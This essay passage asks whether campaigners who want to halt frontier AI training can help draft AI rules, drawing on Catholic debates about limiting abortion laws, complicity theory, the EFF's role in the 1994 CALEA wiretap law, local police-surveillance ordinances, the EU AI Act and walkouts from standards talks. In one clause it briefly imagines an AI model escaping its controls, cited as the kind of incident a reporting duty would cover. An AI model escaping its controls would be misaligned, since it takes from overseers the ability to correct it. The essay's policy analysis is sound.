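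Whether an opponent can help draft safety rules without compromising her integrity depends on what each clause does. A campaigner who has spent years trying to stop frontier training could write a duty to report near misses as part of the same effort. If the panel asked her for a checklist that companies can use to show that a training run is ready to start, she would be using her skills to help the runs begin, and Williams gives her a good reason to decline. He gives her little reason to refuse the work on near misses just because she would rather not be seen with AI executives.

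### Voting for a law that one thinks unjust

Catholic theologians and lawyers have studied a similar problem in unusual detail. Many Catholic legislators want to ban abortion but can vote only on limits to it. The theologians and lawyers assume that abortion is gravely wrong and ask what its opponents may do, so their reasoning is useful whatever one thinks of abortion.

The central text is section 73 of *Evangelium vitae*, a 1995 letter by Pope John Paul II. He considered a legislator whose vote would decide whether a stricter abortion law replaced a more permissive one. If the permissive law cannot be fully repealed, and the legislator's absolute opposition to abortion is well known, the legislator may support proposals "aimed at limiting the harm done by such a law". He held that this is a proper attempt to limit an evil, not wrongful cooperation with it.

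In *The Catholic Lawmaker and the Problem of a Seriously Unjust Law* (2002), the moral theologian Rodríguez Luño argues that this permission applies only when the legislator's vote is decisive. In his view, if the stricter law would replace the permissive one without the legislator's help, the legislator must abstain. If the permissive law is certain to win, he should vote against both. And if he can remove bad clauses without voting for the final text, he must not vote for it.

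A halt group could meet most of the conditions. British law already leaves companies largely free to train frontier models, a ban is out of reach for now, and PauseAI's aims are well known. But a group on an advisory panel rarely has the deciding vote. If the AI Security Institute will publish its standards anyway, by Rodríguez Luño's reasoning the group may help improve the draft but should not endorse the result.

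The bishop and bioethicist Fisher (2006), in *The Duties of a Catholic Politician with Respect to Bio-Lawmaking*, describes a parliamentary version of this. A legislator opposes a bill from the start, votes for every amendment that restricts the practice, and then votes against the final bill. Fisher also imagines how this could go wrong. A Spanish politician wants to add a week's "cooling off" period to a bill on assisted suicide, but worries that a few wavering colleagues will then vote for the bill because "at least there are safeguards". A halt group that improves a weak AI bill could likewise save it from defeat, even if the group then votes or campaigns against it.

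An Italian dispute shows why it helps to have asked for the ban first. In 1980 the Radical Party began collecting signatures for a referendum to loosen the abortion law. The Pro-Life Movement responded with two proposals. One allowed abortion only when the mother's life was in danger, while the other also allowed it for serious risks to her physical health. In February 1981 the Constitutional Court accepted only the milder one, and the Italian bishops backed it. Raniero La Valle, a senator elected on the Communist list, objected that Italy would be introducing abortion with "the active participation of Catholic voters". The journal *La Civiltà Cattolica* answered that the movement had not freely chosen this text. Rodríguez Luño thinks the rejected proposal made this very clear. ControlAI, which took a full bill to the prime minister's office, could give a similar answer if it later worked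 on a weaker rule, but a group that had never publicly asked for a halt would find that harder.

### When the same words restrict and permit

The legal philosopher Finnis (1996), in *Unjust Laws in a Democratic Society*, examined a bill that reads "Abortion is lawful up to 16 weeks". In a country that bans abortion, the bill would legalize some abortions. In a country that allows abortion up to 24 weeks, the same bill would prohibit abortions between 16 and 24 weeks. Finnis thinks an opponent of abortion may support the bill in the second country, because she chooses the prohibition and accepts the continued permission before 16 weeks as a bad side effect. In Catholic terms, her cooperation with the wrong is only *material*, because she gives some help without intending it. A serious enough reason can justify material cooperation, whereas *formal* cooperation, which means intending the wrong,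 is never allowed.

For AI, this means that the same clause can be acceptable one year and unacceptable the next. Suppose a draft law requires a licence for large training runs. Where companies now need no licence, the law restricts them, and a halt advocate can help to write it. But if the Sanders and Casar bill had passed and stopped training until a regulator's rules were ready, the same clause would allow training to start again. On Finnis's account, a halt advocate who believed that all such training was gravely wrong could not then support it. Rodríguez Luño similarly thinks that where abortion is illegal but a permissive law seems certain to come, an opponent may not propose a milder one to head it off.

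Finnis saw that onlookers can't tell these intentions apart. An opponent's vote looks like the vote of someone who approves of abortion before 16 weeks, and it may persuade others that such abortions are acceptable, much as joining a panel can lend it legitimacy. He therefore says that the opponent must first make a real attempt to win full protection, and must also explain her vote and keep saying in public that the remaining permission is wrong. Finnis applies his argument to people who draft laws as well as to those who vote on them. A halt group could not meet his conditions if it signed a confidentiality agreement that stopped it from explaining itself.

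Colin Harte, a British campaigner, worked in the 1980s for laws to restrict abortion (Catholic News Agency, 2005), but he later rejected this approach. In *Changing Unjust Laws Justly*, he argues that John Paul II approved only of *just* proposals for limiting harm, according to a description by the bookseller Woodslane. He considers a law unjust in itself if it protects most unborn children but leaves out those who are disabled or were conceived through rape, and he thinks such a law breaks solidarity with the weakest. Harte would refuse to support it even if refusing led to more abortions, according to the National Catholic Register's *Defend Life in All its Conditions*. The review attributes his change of mind partly to Alison Davis, an activist born with a disability for which doctors commonly offer abortion.

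Finnis thinks an opponent should consider what she is choosing to change in the law as it stands, while Harte thinks she should consider whether the proposal is fair to everyone it ought to protect. Harte's objection has little force against a rule on incident reports, because a misaligned superintelligence would endanger everyone and the rule doesn't sacrifice anybody in particular. It has more force against exemptions. Suppose a government offers independent testing of all commercial models if the halt group stops objecting to an exemption for military ones. People in war zones would be left with the risk. Harte's reasoning would lead the group to refuse. Finnis's would let it support the testing but not promise to keep quiet about the exemption.

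Opponents of AI also have a reason to be more cautious than Finnis was with abortion. In his example, the stricter law protects identifiable children between 16 and 24 weeks, whatever happens to the rest. A slightly better safeguard against extinction may protect nobody, because the catastrophe either happens to everyone or doesn't happen. If material cooperation needs serious benefits to justify it, a halt advocate has to show that the safeguard would noticeably change the odds, or that it would prevent smaller harms that matter by themselves.

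### Banning part of a practice or explaining how to do it

In *Cooperation and Immoral Laws* (2012), the bioethicist Helen Watt places herself between Finnis and Harte. She accepts partial bans but rejects any rule that tells people how to carry out or prepare a wrong. For instance, she would let an opponent of IVF ban the creation of surplus embryos, but not instruct clinics on how to do IVF without them. She even has doubts about requiring a third doctor's signature before an abortion. The requirement would slow the process, but the legislator would intend doctors to pass the form along, which is part of preparing the abortion.

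In AI policy, a cap on the computing power of training runs is a partial ban, so Watt's principle would allow it. A licensing office that advised companies on how to improve their applications would be the kind of regulation she rejects, but only if the training it licensed was wrong, because she does not object to regulating permissible acts. ControlAI can therefore ask for licences for AI short of superintelligence without contradicting itself, because it does not think building such AI is wrong.

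Rules requiring incident reports do well on this test. Watt (2020), in *Improving Unjust Laws Without Inviting Unjust Plans*, says that the law may impose duties on wrongdoers after the act, as it expects dangerous drivers to stop and look after their victims. A duty to report that a model has escaped its controls would be similar, but a duty to file a safety plan before training would not, even though it might prevent the escape.

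This result is uncomfortable because a regulator who examines plans in advance can refuse them. The distinction is also hard to maintain in practice. "No large training run without independent approval" is a ban with an exception, but companies will read it as an instruction to apply for approval. Watt recognises this difficulty, noting that a waiting period before an abortion can be a simple ban on acting too soon, or can become regulation once the law tells doctors what paperwork to complete. A halt advocate who accepts her principle could write the prohibition and leave the application forms to somebody else, though critics may reasonably question how much that changes.

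### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin begin with a case that a strict rule like Watt's handles badly. Soyo_Kim (2025) reproduces it in *Lepora and Goodin (2013) On Complicity and Compromise (1)*. After a medical information session in a war-torn country, a young soldier asked the speaker whether he should use condoms when he raped. The speaker had no doubt that the soldier had a duty not to rape, but answered yes, because an infection or an unwanted pregnancy would add to the victim's suffering. The answer was also advice on how to commit a terrible crime, and the speaker recognised that the answer was debatable.

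*On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin's (2017) summary of their book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution must be at least potentially causal. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a *co-principal* with full responsibility. Someone whose involvement could not have any effect, such as a person who pardons a wrong wholly in the past, may be less than complicit.

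Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that a person can be complicit in a wrong by knowingly contributing to it, even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose. Sharing the purpose makes the complicity worse, and so does making a more essential contribution. They also consider how close the contribution was to the wrong, whether she could reverse it, and how often she made it.

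Suppose the wrong is training a model that might kill everyone, and a group that wants to halt the training drafts a clause on incident reports. The clause doesn't help anyone train the model. But the group's involvement might reassure voters, which could contribute causally to the training by reducing the pressure on the company to stop. A group that has thought about co-optation can't claim it was unaware of this risk. Still, its contribution is distant from the training and probably not essential to it, and the group opposes the company's purpose. By Lepora and Goodin's standards, it would be at most slightly complicit.

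Other kinds of work bring a group closer to complicity. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of consultants who adapt and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The consultants count as co-principals in the harm. A halt advocate who designed the approval procedure for one company's next training run, knowing the company needed it to begin, would be in a fairly similar position. An endorsement probably falls in between. The group can withdraw it later, but can't reach everyone it has already reassured.

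Lepora and Goodin think that a complicit act remains wrong in itself but may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good, according to Readings' *On Complicity and Compromise*. That condition is hard to meet for halt advocates who have friends in Parliament. If a sympathetic MP could add near misses to the law through an amendment, the group would not need to lend its name to the government's panel. If ministers will accept the change only from the panel, and the change would expose dangers that companies now hide, the group could be slightly complicit and still right to join.

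## What happened when opponents of surveillance helped write its rules?

In 1994 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, helped Congress write a wiretapping law of the kind EFF had spent the previous two years blocking. The law is still in force, so we can check which of the changes EFF negotiated have lasted. Two later campaigns, over police surveillance in American cities and facial recognition in Europe, faced much the same choice about whether to help write the rules.

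### A wiretap law its opponents helped to draft

By the early 1990s, the FBI feared that new telephone equipment would keep its agents from tapping calls. Agents had once been able to tap a call by finding the copper wires that ran into a house, but digital signals were much harder to intercept, according to the D.C. Circuit's 2006 ruling in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission*. The FBI wanted a law requiring companies to build networks that agents with legal authority could always tap. EFF opposed any such requirement. Its position was roughly that of a halt advocate, although it wanted to stop a design rule and not a technology.

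From 1992 EFF helped to defeat a series of FBI proposals. In August 1994 it explained that Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, who had helped to kill the earlier proposals, had concluded that some version would pass that year. They decided to write a narrower bill themselves and asked EFF to help. Several of EFF's allies in Congress were about to retire or lose their seats. *Cyberspace confrontation* (Garfinkel 1994), in the Boston Globe, reported that EFF's staff thought this session was their best chance to get anything for privacy.

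Rogier van Bakel's 1996 Wired article, *How Good People Helped Make a Bad Law*, reports that EFF's board voted in July 1994 to accept a bargain. EFF would stop opposing the bill if it required police to get a court order before obtaining detailed records of what people did online.

EFF had promised not to oppose the bill, but it had not agreed to endorse it. In an August statement that Farrell (1994) copied to a mailing list, EFF's policy director, Jerry Berman, said the group did "not support the concept" of such a law but preferred this version to any other. He still questioned the need for a law at a House hearing in September, according to EFF's *House Telecommunications Subcommittee Considers Digital Telephony Proposal* (1994). Other people largely missed the distinction. Garfinkel wrote that December that EFF had supported the bill's passage, and a course summary, MIT OpenCourseWare's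 *1994* (2005), describes the group's position the same way.

### The groups that stayed out

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had taken no active part in the subcommittee's work. On 22 September it sent the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee a letter opposing the bill, which the PRIVACY Forum (1994), an email digest, reprinted in full. The ACLU compared the proposal to requiring builders to install a surveillance camera for government use in every new house. It thought the FBI had not shown that it needed the law. American courts had authorised fewer than 1,000 wiretaps in 1993, and the bill would spend $500 million over four years on adapting the telephone network, or about $125,000 per tap.

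In its letter, the ACLU praised some of what EFF had won. It considered the court order requirement for online records a step forward, but wanted Congress to pass it separately and not trade it for a wiretap requirement. It called the bill's exemption for internet services "surely temporary", predicting that the FBI would ask for more once Congress had accepted the principle. It also warned that building wiretapping capacity into the telephone system would make the system more vulnerable, since criminals might learn to use that capacity.

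The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a smaller Washington group, campaigned to stop the bill by publishing 100 reasons to oppose it and asking people to call their representatives. Both houses still passed the bill by voice vote in early October, and President Clinton signed it into law as the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA).

EFF was in trouble almost at once. Members felt betrayed, and one told Garfinkel that the group "was supposed to be out there protecting our rights". The board decided that same October to leave Washington politics. In December Berman and two other senior officials resigned and set up a competing organisation, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). EFF lost funds, cut its staff and moved to San Francisco the next year. John Perry Barlow, one of its founders, was dismayed by how much credibility it had lost "among people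 who didn't take the time to figure out what we did". He was probably right that many of them hadn't, but a group that negotiates in private can hardly expect its supporters to know the details, and they may leave before it can explain.

EFF's funding added to the suspicion. It received $1,052,721 in contributions in 1993, of which telecommunications companies gave $155,000, or about 15%, including $75,000 from AT&T. EFF's co-founder Mitchell Kapor personally gave twice as much as the companies combined. Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's director, alleged that Berman had protected the phone companies by getting the government to pay for the changes to their networks, and that EFF's objections disappeared when the companies' did. The timing is consistent with both his allegation and EFF's explanation, because everyone who negotiated over the bill settled at about the same time. The donations are a fair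 reason to question EFF's motives, but they don't establish what those motives were.

### What EFF got

The Act differed from the FBI's earlier proposals in several ways, and EFF's leaders claimed much of the credit:

- Internet providers, email services and other online services did not have to make their systems ready for wiretaps.
- Police needed a court order, based on specific facts, to get detailed records of online communications. A subpoena, which a judge need not approve, had been enough before.
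- The FBI could not switch on a tap remotely without the phone company's knowledge.
- Phone companies did not have to decrypt messages unless they held the key.
- Phone companies had to protect the privacy of communications that police had no authority to intercept.
- The industry had to publish its technical standards for wiretapping, and anyone could challenge them before the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator.

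The last two addressed a problem that defeating the bill would not have solved. In a memo to the bill's critics, which EFF (1994) circulated, Edwards described a committee of phone companies and equipment makers that had been meeting the FBI for over a year. Its members signed non-disclosure agreements, and its remit did not include privacy. Edwards had no doubt that the companies would build in wiretap access with or without a law. The companies had told Congress that it didn't need to legislate because they were already cooperating.

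By the test suggested earlier for telling a compromise from co-optation, this was a real compromise in 1994, because the new limits restricted the FBI, which had wanted a wider law. The test's other criterion is whether a concession lasts after the group leaves the negotiations, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### What lasted

The internet exemption lasted about eleven years. In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply CALEA to broadband, and in 2005 the FCC did so, though Congress had not amended the law. The FCC relied on a clause in the 1994 Act that let it treat the provider of a new service as a telephone company if the service replaced "a substantial portion" of local telephone service and the public interest required it. The FCC reasoned that broadband had replaced dial-up internet access over telephone lines, and that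 internet calling services had replaced ordinary calls.

EFF, EPIC and CDT, now on the same side, challenged the decision in the D.C. Circuit and lost. The Act exempted companies only "insofar as" they provided information services, and two of the three judges thought the FCC could reasonably apply the law to the part of a broadband company's business that carried signals. The third judge thought the FCC had ignored the text of the statute. Leahy, who had sponsored the Act, complained that the ruling stretched a law for "the telephone system of 1994 to cover the Internet of 2006", according to The Vindicator's *Court rules that phones must accept police taps* (2006).

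The ACLU's first prediction was largely right. A careful opponent could have seen the danger in 1994, because the exemption and the clause that weakened it were in the same definition. The exemption still kept email and similar services outside the wiretap requirement, and the early commercial internet grew for a decade without it.

The right to challenge technical standards achieved less than Edwards hoped. CDT's *CALEA Background* (2010) describes how the group used this right. In 1998 CDT asked the FCC to stop the FBI from using the Act to expand its powers. The following year the FCC mostly sided with the FBI, requiring mobile companies to supply callers' locations and ordering six additional surveillance capabilities. An appeals court sent four of the six back to the FCC in 2000, but the FCC approved them again in 2002. CDT concluded that the FBI had used CALEA to expand its surveillance,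 contrary to what Congress intended. Berman's own organisation was now saying much of what the ACLU had said in 1994. But it could argue its case publicly, with published documents and a right of appeal, which nobody outside the secret committee had been able to do.

The stronger protection for online records has lasted best. Police still have to give a judge specific facts showing that the records matter to an investigation. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this standard was too weak for a week or more of mobile phone location records, for which police generally need a full warrant. Courts have thus been able to treat the 1994 rule as a minimum and build on it. The rule probably survived because judges apply it case by case, and no agency had the power to redefine it.

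The encryption rule is evidence that one concession need not lead to all the others. Declassified documents show that officials had planned since 1991 to use the telephone bill as a "beachhead" for a later encryption law, according to MIT OpenCourseWare. The FBI did return to the issue, most publicly in its 2016 dispute with Apple, but that dispute ended without a law requiring companies to decrypt their customers' messages.

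### Salt Typhoon

The ACLU's second prediction took thirty years to test. In 2024 it emerged that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone and broadband companies. Gallagher (2026) reported in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that they had breached at least nine companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had copied information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

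EFF (2024) blamed the access routes that companies had built for the police, probably to comply with CALEA. It cited a precedent in Greece, where unknown intruders used a similar system to spy on more than 100 senior officials in 2004 and 2005. It also said that China might now know more than Americans did about whom the US government was watching.

CALEA probably didn't cause the break-in, however. The hackers got into the networks through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). Fortune (2024) reported that officials believed the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information, not only wiretap data. They would very likely have attacked the phone companies anyway. But the law did ensure that every large network contained a wiretap system for intruders to find, which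 is close to what the ACLU had feared.

The breach also revived a clause from 1994, the duty to prevent unauthorised interception. In January 2025, days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that this duty required companies to secure their networks against hackers, for instance by changing default passwords and fixing known flaws. Industry associations asked the FCC to reverse the ruling. EPIC (2025), which had tried to stop CALEA in 1994, now defended the security duty that the FCC had found in it. In November 2025 the FCC, under new leadership, withdrew the ruling, arguing that the clause covered wiretaps in one part of a network and not the management of the whole, and that companies had already agreed to voluntary improvements.

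Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, called the January decision the agency's only meaningful response to the attack and compared the voluntary promises to "handshake agreements without teeth" (*Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025). In September 2026 two senators introduced a bill for security practices that would also be voluntary (The Record, *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*). Edwards had presented the privacy duty as one of the main reasons to accept his bill. For thirty years the FCC did not use that duty to make companies defend their networks against hackers. The January decision was the first to do so, and it lasted ten months.

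### Did EFF win?

Barlow had grounds for saying of the negotiations, "I think we won". EFF obtained the rule on online records, kept the internet out of the law for a decade and prevented remote taps. He also believed Congress would have passed a worse law without EFF's involvement. Critics answered that EFF, the country's best-known defender of online freedom, had given its approval to a surveillance law. Legislators who wanted to vote for the bill could point out that its main opponent had helped write it.

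The critics' most damaging evidence is a remark by Edwards, who reportedly announced that there would have been no bill without Berman's help. But the report is weak, because Farrell, a graduate student, was paraphrasing and hoped somebody else had the exact words. Politicians also often thank their helpers generously. Even if the report is accurate, the remark has two possible explanations. Berman's drafting may have made the bill acceptable to Leahy and Edwards, or his group's silence may have made it safe for everybody else.

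Nobody can know whether the opponents could have stopped the bill. It had missed its target of a vote by mid-September, and the session was nearly over. EPIC believed the bill was in serious trouble, though a campaigning group has good reason to tell its supporters that they are winning. But the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, was lobbying for the bill in person, and the payment of $500 million had removed the phone companies' strongest objection. Rotenberg stressed that payment, but it weakens the charge that EFF had lent the bill legitimacy, because EFF's name mattered less if the money had already won over the industry.

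A defeat of the bill in October 1994 might have been temporary, too. Edwards was retiring, and the Oklahoma City bombing the following April increased the pressure for new police powers. A later bill might have had no internet exemption. Or the campaigners might have kept winning, as they had since 1992.

In the previous section's formula, the two camps disagreed mainly about *h*, the chance of stopping the activity if EFF stayed out. EFF thought it was close to zero, in which case almost any real improvement justified the deal. Edwards's memo supports EFF on this point, because even if the bill had died, the companies would have gone on meeting the FBI in private. EFF's decision to stop opposing the bill is harder to defend. It could have offered drafting advice, as it did, and still voted in July to oppose the final bill. Leahy and Edwards might then have refused to include the court order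 for online records, but this was never tested because EFF accepted their terms.

### Asking a city council before the police buy a camera

In 2016, the ACLU promoted a model bill to regulate police surveillance, called Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS). The ACLU had refused to bargain over CALEA 22 years earlier and had walked out of federal talks on facial recognition in 2015. More than twenty American cities and counties have passed versions of the bill. Under the model, police must get the elected council's approval before they acquire or use a surveillance tool such as a licence-plate reader. They must first publish a report on what the tool does and a policy on how they will use it. The council then holds a public hearing, and it should approve the tool only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including any harm to civil liberties. If the tool is approved, the police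 must report every year on how they used it.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group that wants to abolish police surveillance, objects that such laws legitimise what they regulate. Under the ordinance, a police department that buys a drone also gets a written policy and a vote by elected representatives. Residents who object hear that the city has already consulted them. Activists who might have organised against the drone have instead spent their time suggesting amendments to its policy.

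This resembles the complaint of Young's activists about the welfare council, except that a city council with a CCOPS ordinance can refuse a surveillance tool. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance also banned city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Campaigners got a procedure for most tools and a ban on one in the same law, which suggests that regulation doesn't always make a ban harder to win.

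The coalition's argument looks stronger in light of what councils and courts have done since. San Diego's privacy advisory board recommended rejecting a network of streetlight cameras and licence-plate readers, but the council approved it in 2023. In San Francisco, police watched the 2020 protests through a business district's cameras without asking the Board of Supervisors. The ACLU and EFF helped activists sue, but a judge ruled for the city because the police had used the same cameras once, before the ordinance took effect. In 2024, the city's voters passed a measure that lets police try new surveillance technology for a year before seeking approval.

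Counting the tools that councils have approved and rejected could overstate or understate the effect of these laws. Councils often vote on equipment that the police already own, which makes refusal awkward and approval nearly automatic. But a police chief who expects to lose may never ask for a tool, and a policy may become much stricter before it reaches a vote. Neither would appear in the count. It would be better to compare the tools that police actually use in similar cities with and without an ordinance.

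Los Angeles offers a rough version of that comparison. It had no CCOPS ordinance when the coalition campaigned against two predictive policing programmes, which used data to pick out people and places for extra attention. The coalition sued for documents, published what it found and filled the police commission's meetings with angry residents. The department ended one programme, LASER, in 2019 after a critical report by its inspector general. It dropped the other, PredPol, in 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on its budget. The coalition therefore can't claim all the credit, and it believes the department continued similar methods under another name. Still, a group that rejected oversight helped to end two programmes, partly by obtaining the documents. A CCOPS ordinance would have made the police publish some of those without a lawsuit.

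### A European ban with exceptions

In 2020, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, helped launch Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that sought from the start to ban *biometric mass surveillance*. The coalition defined this as using people's faces, gait or other bodily features to identify or track them in public places without a specific reason to suspect them. In 2021 it started a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition. The European Commission must respond to such a petition if it gets a million signatures, but this one fell far short.

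The idea of a ban gained more support from officials than from petitioners. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would forbid police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three broad exceptions. Two months later, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to remove the exceptions. National governments wanted to keep them and largely prevailed in negotiations that December.

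The final Act prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places unless they need it for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

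A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In urgent cases police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Police may not use the exceptions until their country passes a law allowing them. The Act does not apply to national security, and it lets police run facial recognition on recorded footage under looser conditions. Other prohibitions have fewer gaps. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, and employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Neither ban was in the Commission's first draft, and the campaigners, the data protection authorities and Parliament can share the credit for adding them.

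EDRi was openly dissatisfied. Ella Jakubowska, one of its policy advisers, said after the December deal that the law had "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc". This overstated the law, because under the Act police can use the technology only if their own parliament authorises it, and a parliament may forbid it completely. Her claim was more plausible as a political judgment, because a minister who wants live facial recognition can now copy a list of purposes from European law and say that the result complies with it.

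Finnis's 16-week bill helps explain the disagreement. The article restricts police in countries where they already scanned crowds freely, but it may encourage police to start in countries where no force had dared to try. One text had to cover 27 countries, so the campaigners could not choose between those effects. But they were on record as having asked for the full ban, and they remained free to attack the exceptions. Finnis thought an opponent of a compromise needs both, and EFF had given up that freedom in July 1994. Reclaim Your Face's 2024 guide to fighting biometric surveillance under the new Act encouraged activists to press their own parliaments for stricter laws.

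The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, and Hungary challenged them the next month. Its parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended one. Going to a banned march was a minor offence punishable by a fine, not one of the serious crimes on the EU's list. EDRi and Hungarian civil liberties groups argued that the system broke the AI Act. Much depended on whether it counted as "real-time", which was unclear because police would send images to a government institute for matching instead of scanning the crowd directly. The campaigners thought it did if the results came back quickly enough to affect the march.

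The Act leaves most enforcement to national authorities, which works poorly when the national government is using the cameras. Budapest Pride went ahead in June with a record crowd, and the police decided not to fine those who came. The size of the crowd protected them before any regulator did. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include facial recognition on recorded footage, by up to 16 months.

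## What does walking out of the talks achieve?

Opponents who walk out of talks usually do so because the talks are going nowhere or because they think the organisers have already decided the result. They hope the process will collapse or at least lose credibility. Critics have walked out of American talks on facial recognition, work on an international web standard, a German study of genetically modified crops and a British public dialogue on GM food. Only the British process stopped soon afterwards, and the walkout was only part of the reason.

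The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organisation can use *voice*, which means complaining or arguing for change, or *exit*, which means leaving. The idea came to him in Nigeria, where the railways were poor but few people demanded reform. The most dissatisfied freight customers had switched to private truckers, so the railways no longer heard from them (Lowenstein 2025). Hirschman thought a lazy monopoly might even want to offer a way out to "those whose voice might be uncomfortable" (quoted in Washington Monthly). A convenor of safety talks may likewise be relieved when its most persistent critic resigns.

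Yet voice also depends on being able to exit. Business partners listen to each other partly because either could leave. George Fox University's *The Efficacy of Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* reports that Hirschman called the threat of exit one of a member's "most potent weapons", but that an organisation can weaken it by making members lose more if they leave. A campaign group that leaves could lose, among other things, the access and funding it has come to rely on.

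A threat to leave gives a group influence when the convenor would lose something it needs and believes the group could bear the consequences of leaving. Unlike unhappy customers, who take their money with them, campaigners on a panel can usually withdraw only their work and their good name, which some convenors need much more than others.

### Talks that could finish without the critics

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, brought companies and privacy advocates together to write a voluntary code for commercial facial recognition. The advocates wanted companies to ask people's permission before identifying them by their faces. They first proposed this as a general rule with exceptions, then offered a narrower version. The companies accepted neither, as Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition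 Talks* reported.

Nine advocates, from EFF, the ACLU, CDT and six other organisations, left the talks in June 2015, after 16 months. In a joint statement published by EFF, they wrote that they could not get agreement even on a case they considered basic: that people should be able to walk down a public street without companies they had never heard of tracking them and identifying them by name.

Alvaro Bedoya, one of the nine, said that without consumer groups there was no "multi" in the multistakeholder process. NTIA replied that it was disappointed and would continue with anyone who wanted to stay. A year later the remaining participants agreed on NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, which left each company to decide how to apply the recommendations. It encouraged companies to "consider" matters such as whether people had enrolled voluntarily,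 but did not recommend asking for consent. It also encouraged them to give people some control over the sharing of their facial data, but only when the data went to unaffiliated companies that did not already have it.

The advertising industry welcomed the recommendations. Most of the groups that had left said the recommendations did not deserve the name "best practices" and argued that they helped make the case for legislation. U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016) reproduces their statement. The walkout damaged the result a little. NTIA's own record, *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, attributes the consensus only to "a group of stakeholders", and The National Law Review (2016) mentioned the nine departures when it reported on the new guidelines.

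The advocates probably would not have obtained a better text by staying. The Consumer Federation of America had already taken part in an NTIA process on privacy notices in mobile apps, and could not support the resulting code. In *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, Grant (2015) said the second process also disappointed the federation because companies had no incentive to accept anything that might constrain their business. If the talks failed, the companies could go on using facial recognition as before, so they had little to fear from the advocates' departure.

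Grant wanted Congress to pass a privacy law, but state and city laws proved more useful. Since 2008, Illinois had required companies to get written consent before scanning anyone's face. Residents were already suing Facebook under that law when the advocates left the talks, and the company later paid $650 million to settle. The ACLU sued the facial recognition company Clearview AI under the same law in 2020, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed not to sell access to its face database to most private businesses nationwide. In 2020 Portland, Oregon, went further than San Francisco by also banning private businesses from using facial recognition in shops, restaurants and other places open to the public.

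The walkout did not cause these victories, and the Illinois law was older than the talks. But the advocates could risk leaving because Illinois already had a consent rule that courts could enforce. If they had stayed and endorsed a code that didn't require consent, companies could have cited their endorsement to oppose similar laws in other states.

### When the advertisers walked out too

Do Not Track was a signal that a web browser could send to ask websites not to follow a user's activity across the internet. In 2011, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, set up a working group to define what the signal meant and how websites should respond to it. The signal had no effect unless websites and advertising companies chose to respect it.

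Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had helped develop Do Not Track, resigned in July 2013. In his email, *Re: Resignation from the Tracking Protection Working Group* (W3C, 2013), he counted 10 meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails. The group was 18 months behind schedule and still had not agreed on what information websites could collect, or on whether they could ignore a browser whose settings broke the standard. A month earlier, Mayer had told his colleagues they should accept their disagreement if they could not reach consensus by the end of July. The chairs let the deadline pass. The group lost his time and expertise but could continue without them.

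A colleague who shared some of Mayer's frustration thought he was leaving at the wrong moment. The chairs had just chosen a draft to work from and rejected the advertisers' main amendments, which the colleague considered the most important progress in two years. Mayer doubted the draft could succeed, and quoted objections to it from privacy groups as well as advertisers.

He was right about the advertisers. In September their trade group, the Digital Advertising Alliance, left too, declaring that the working group had "reached the end of its useful life". It announced a rival process, with a first meeting three weeks later, as the law blog Inside Privacy (2013) reported. Peter Swire, who had recently co-chaired the working group, agreed that it had no path to consensus. The group had not yet defined "tracking". A privacy advocate and the advertisers had left the same talks within two months,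 so a walkout by one side is poor evidence that the organisers favoured the other.

The working group continued for more than five years and produced a nearly complete specification. W3C closed the group in January 2019 (Xueyuan, 2019). It published the specification as a Note, which is not a standard. According to W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, too few websites and browsers had adopted the specification, and there was no sign that browser makers planned to.

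The advertisers' exit harmed the standard more than Mayer's did because the advertisers would have had to follow it. Likewise, a voluntary code for AI would lose much of its purpose if a leading AI company refused to sign. Its drafters could still finish it without a group that wanted a halt, as happened with the EU's code of practice after some organisations left.

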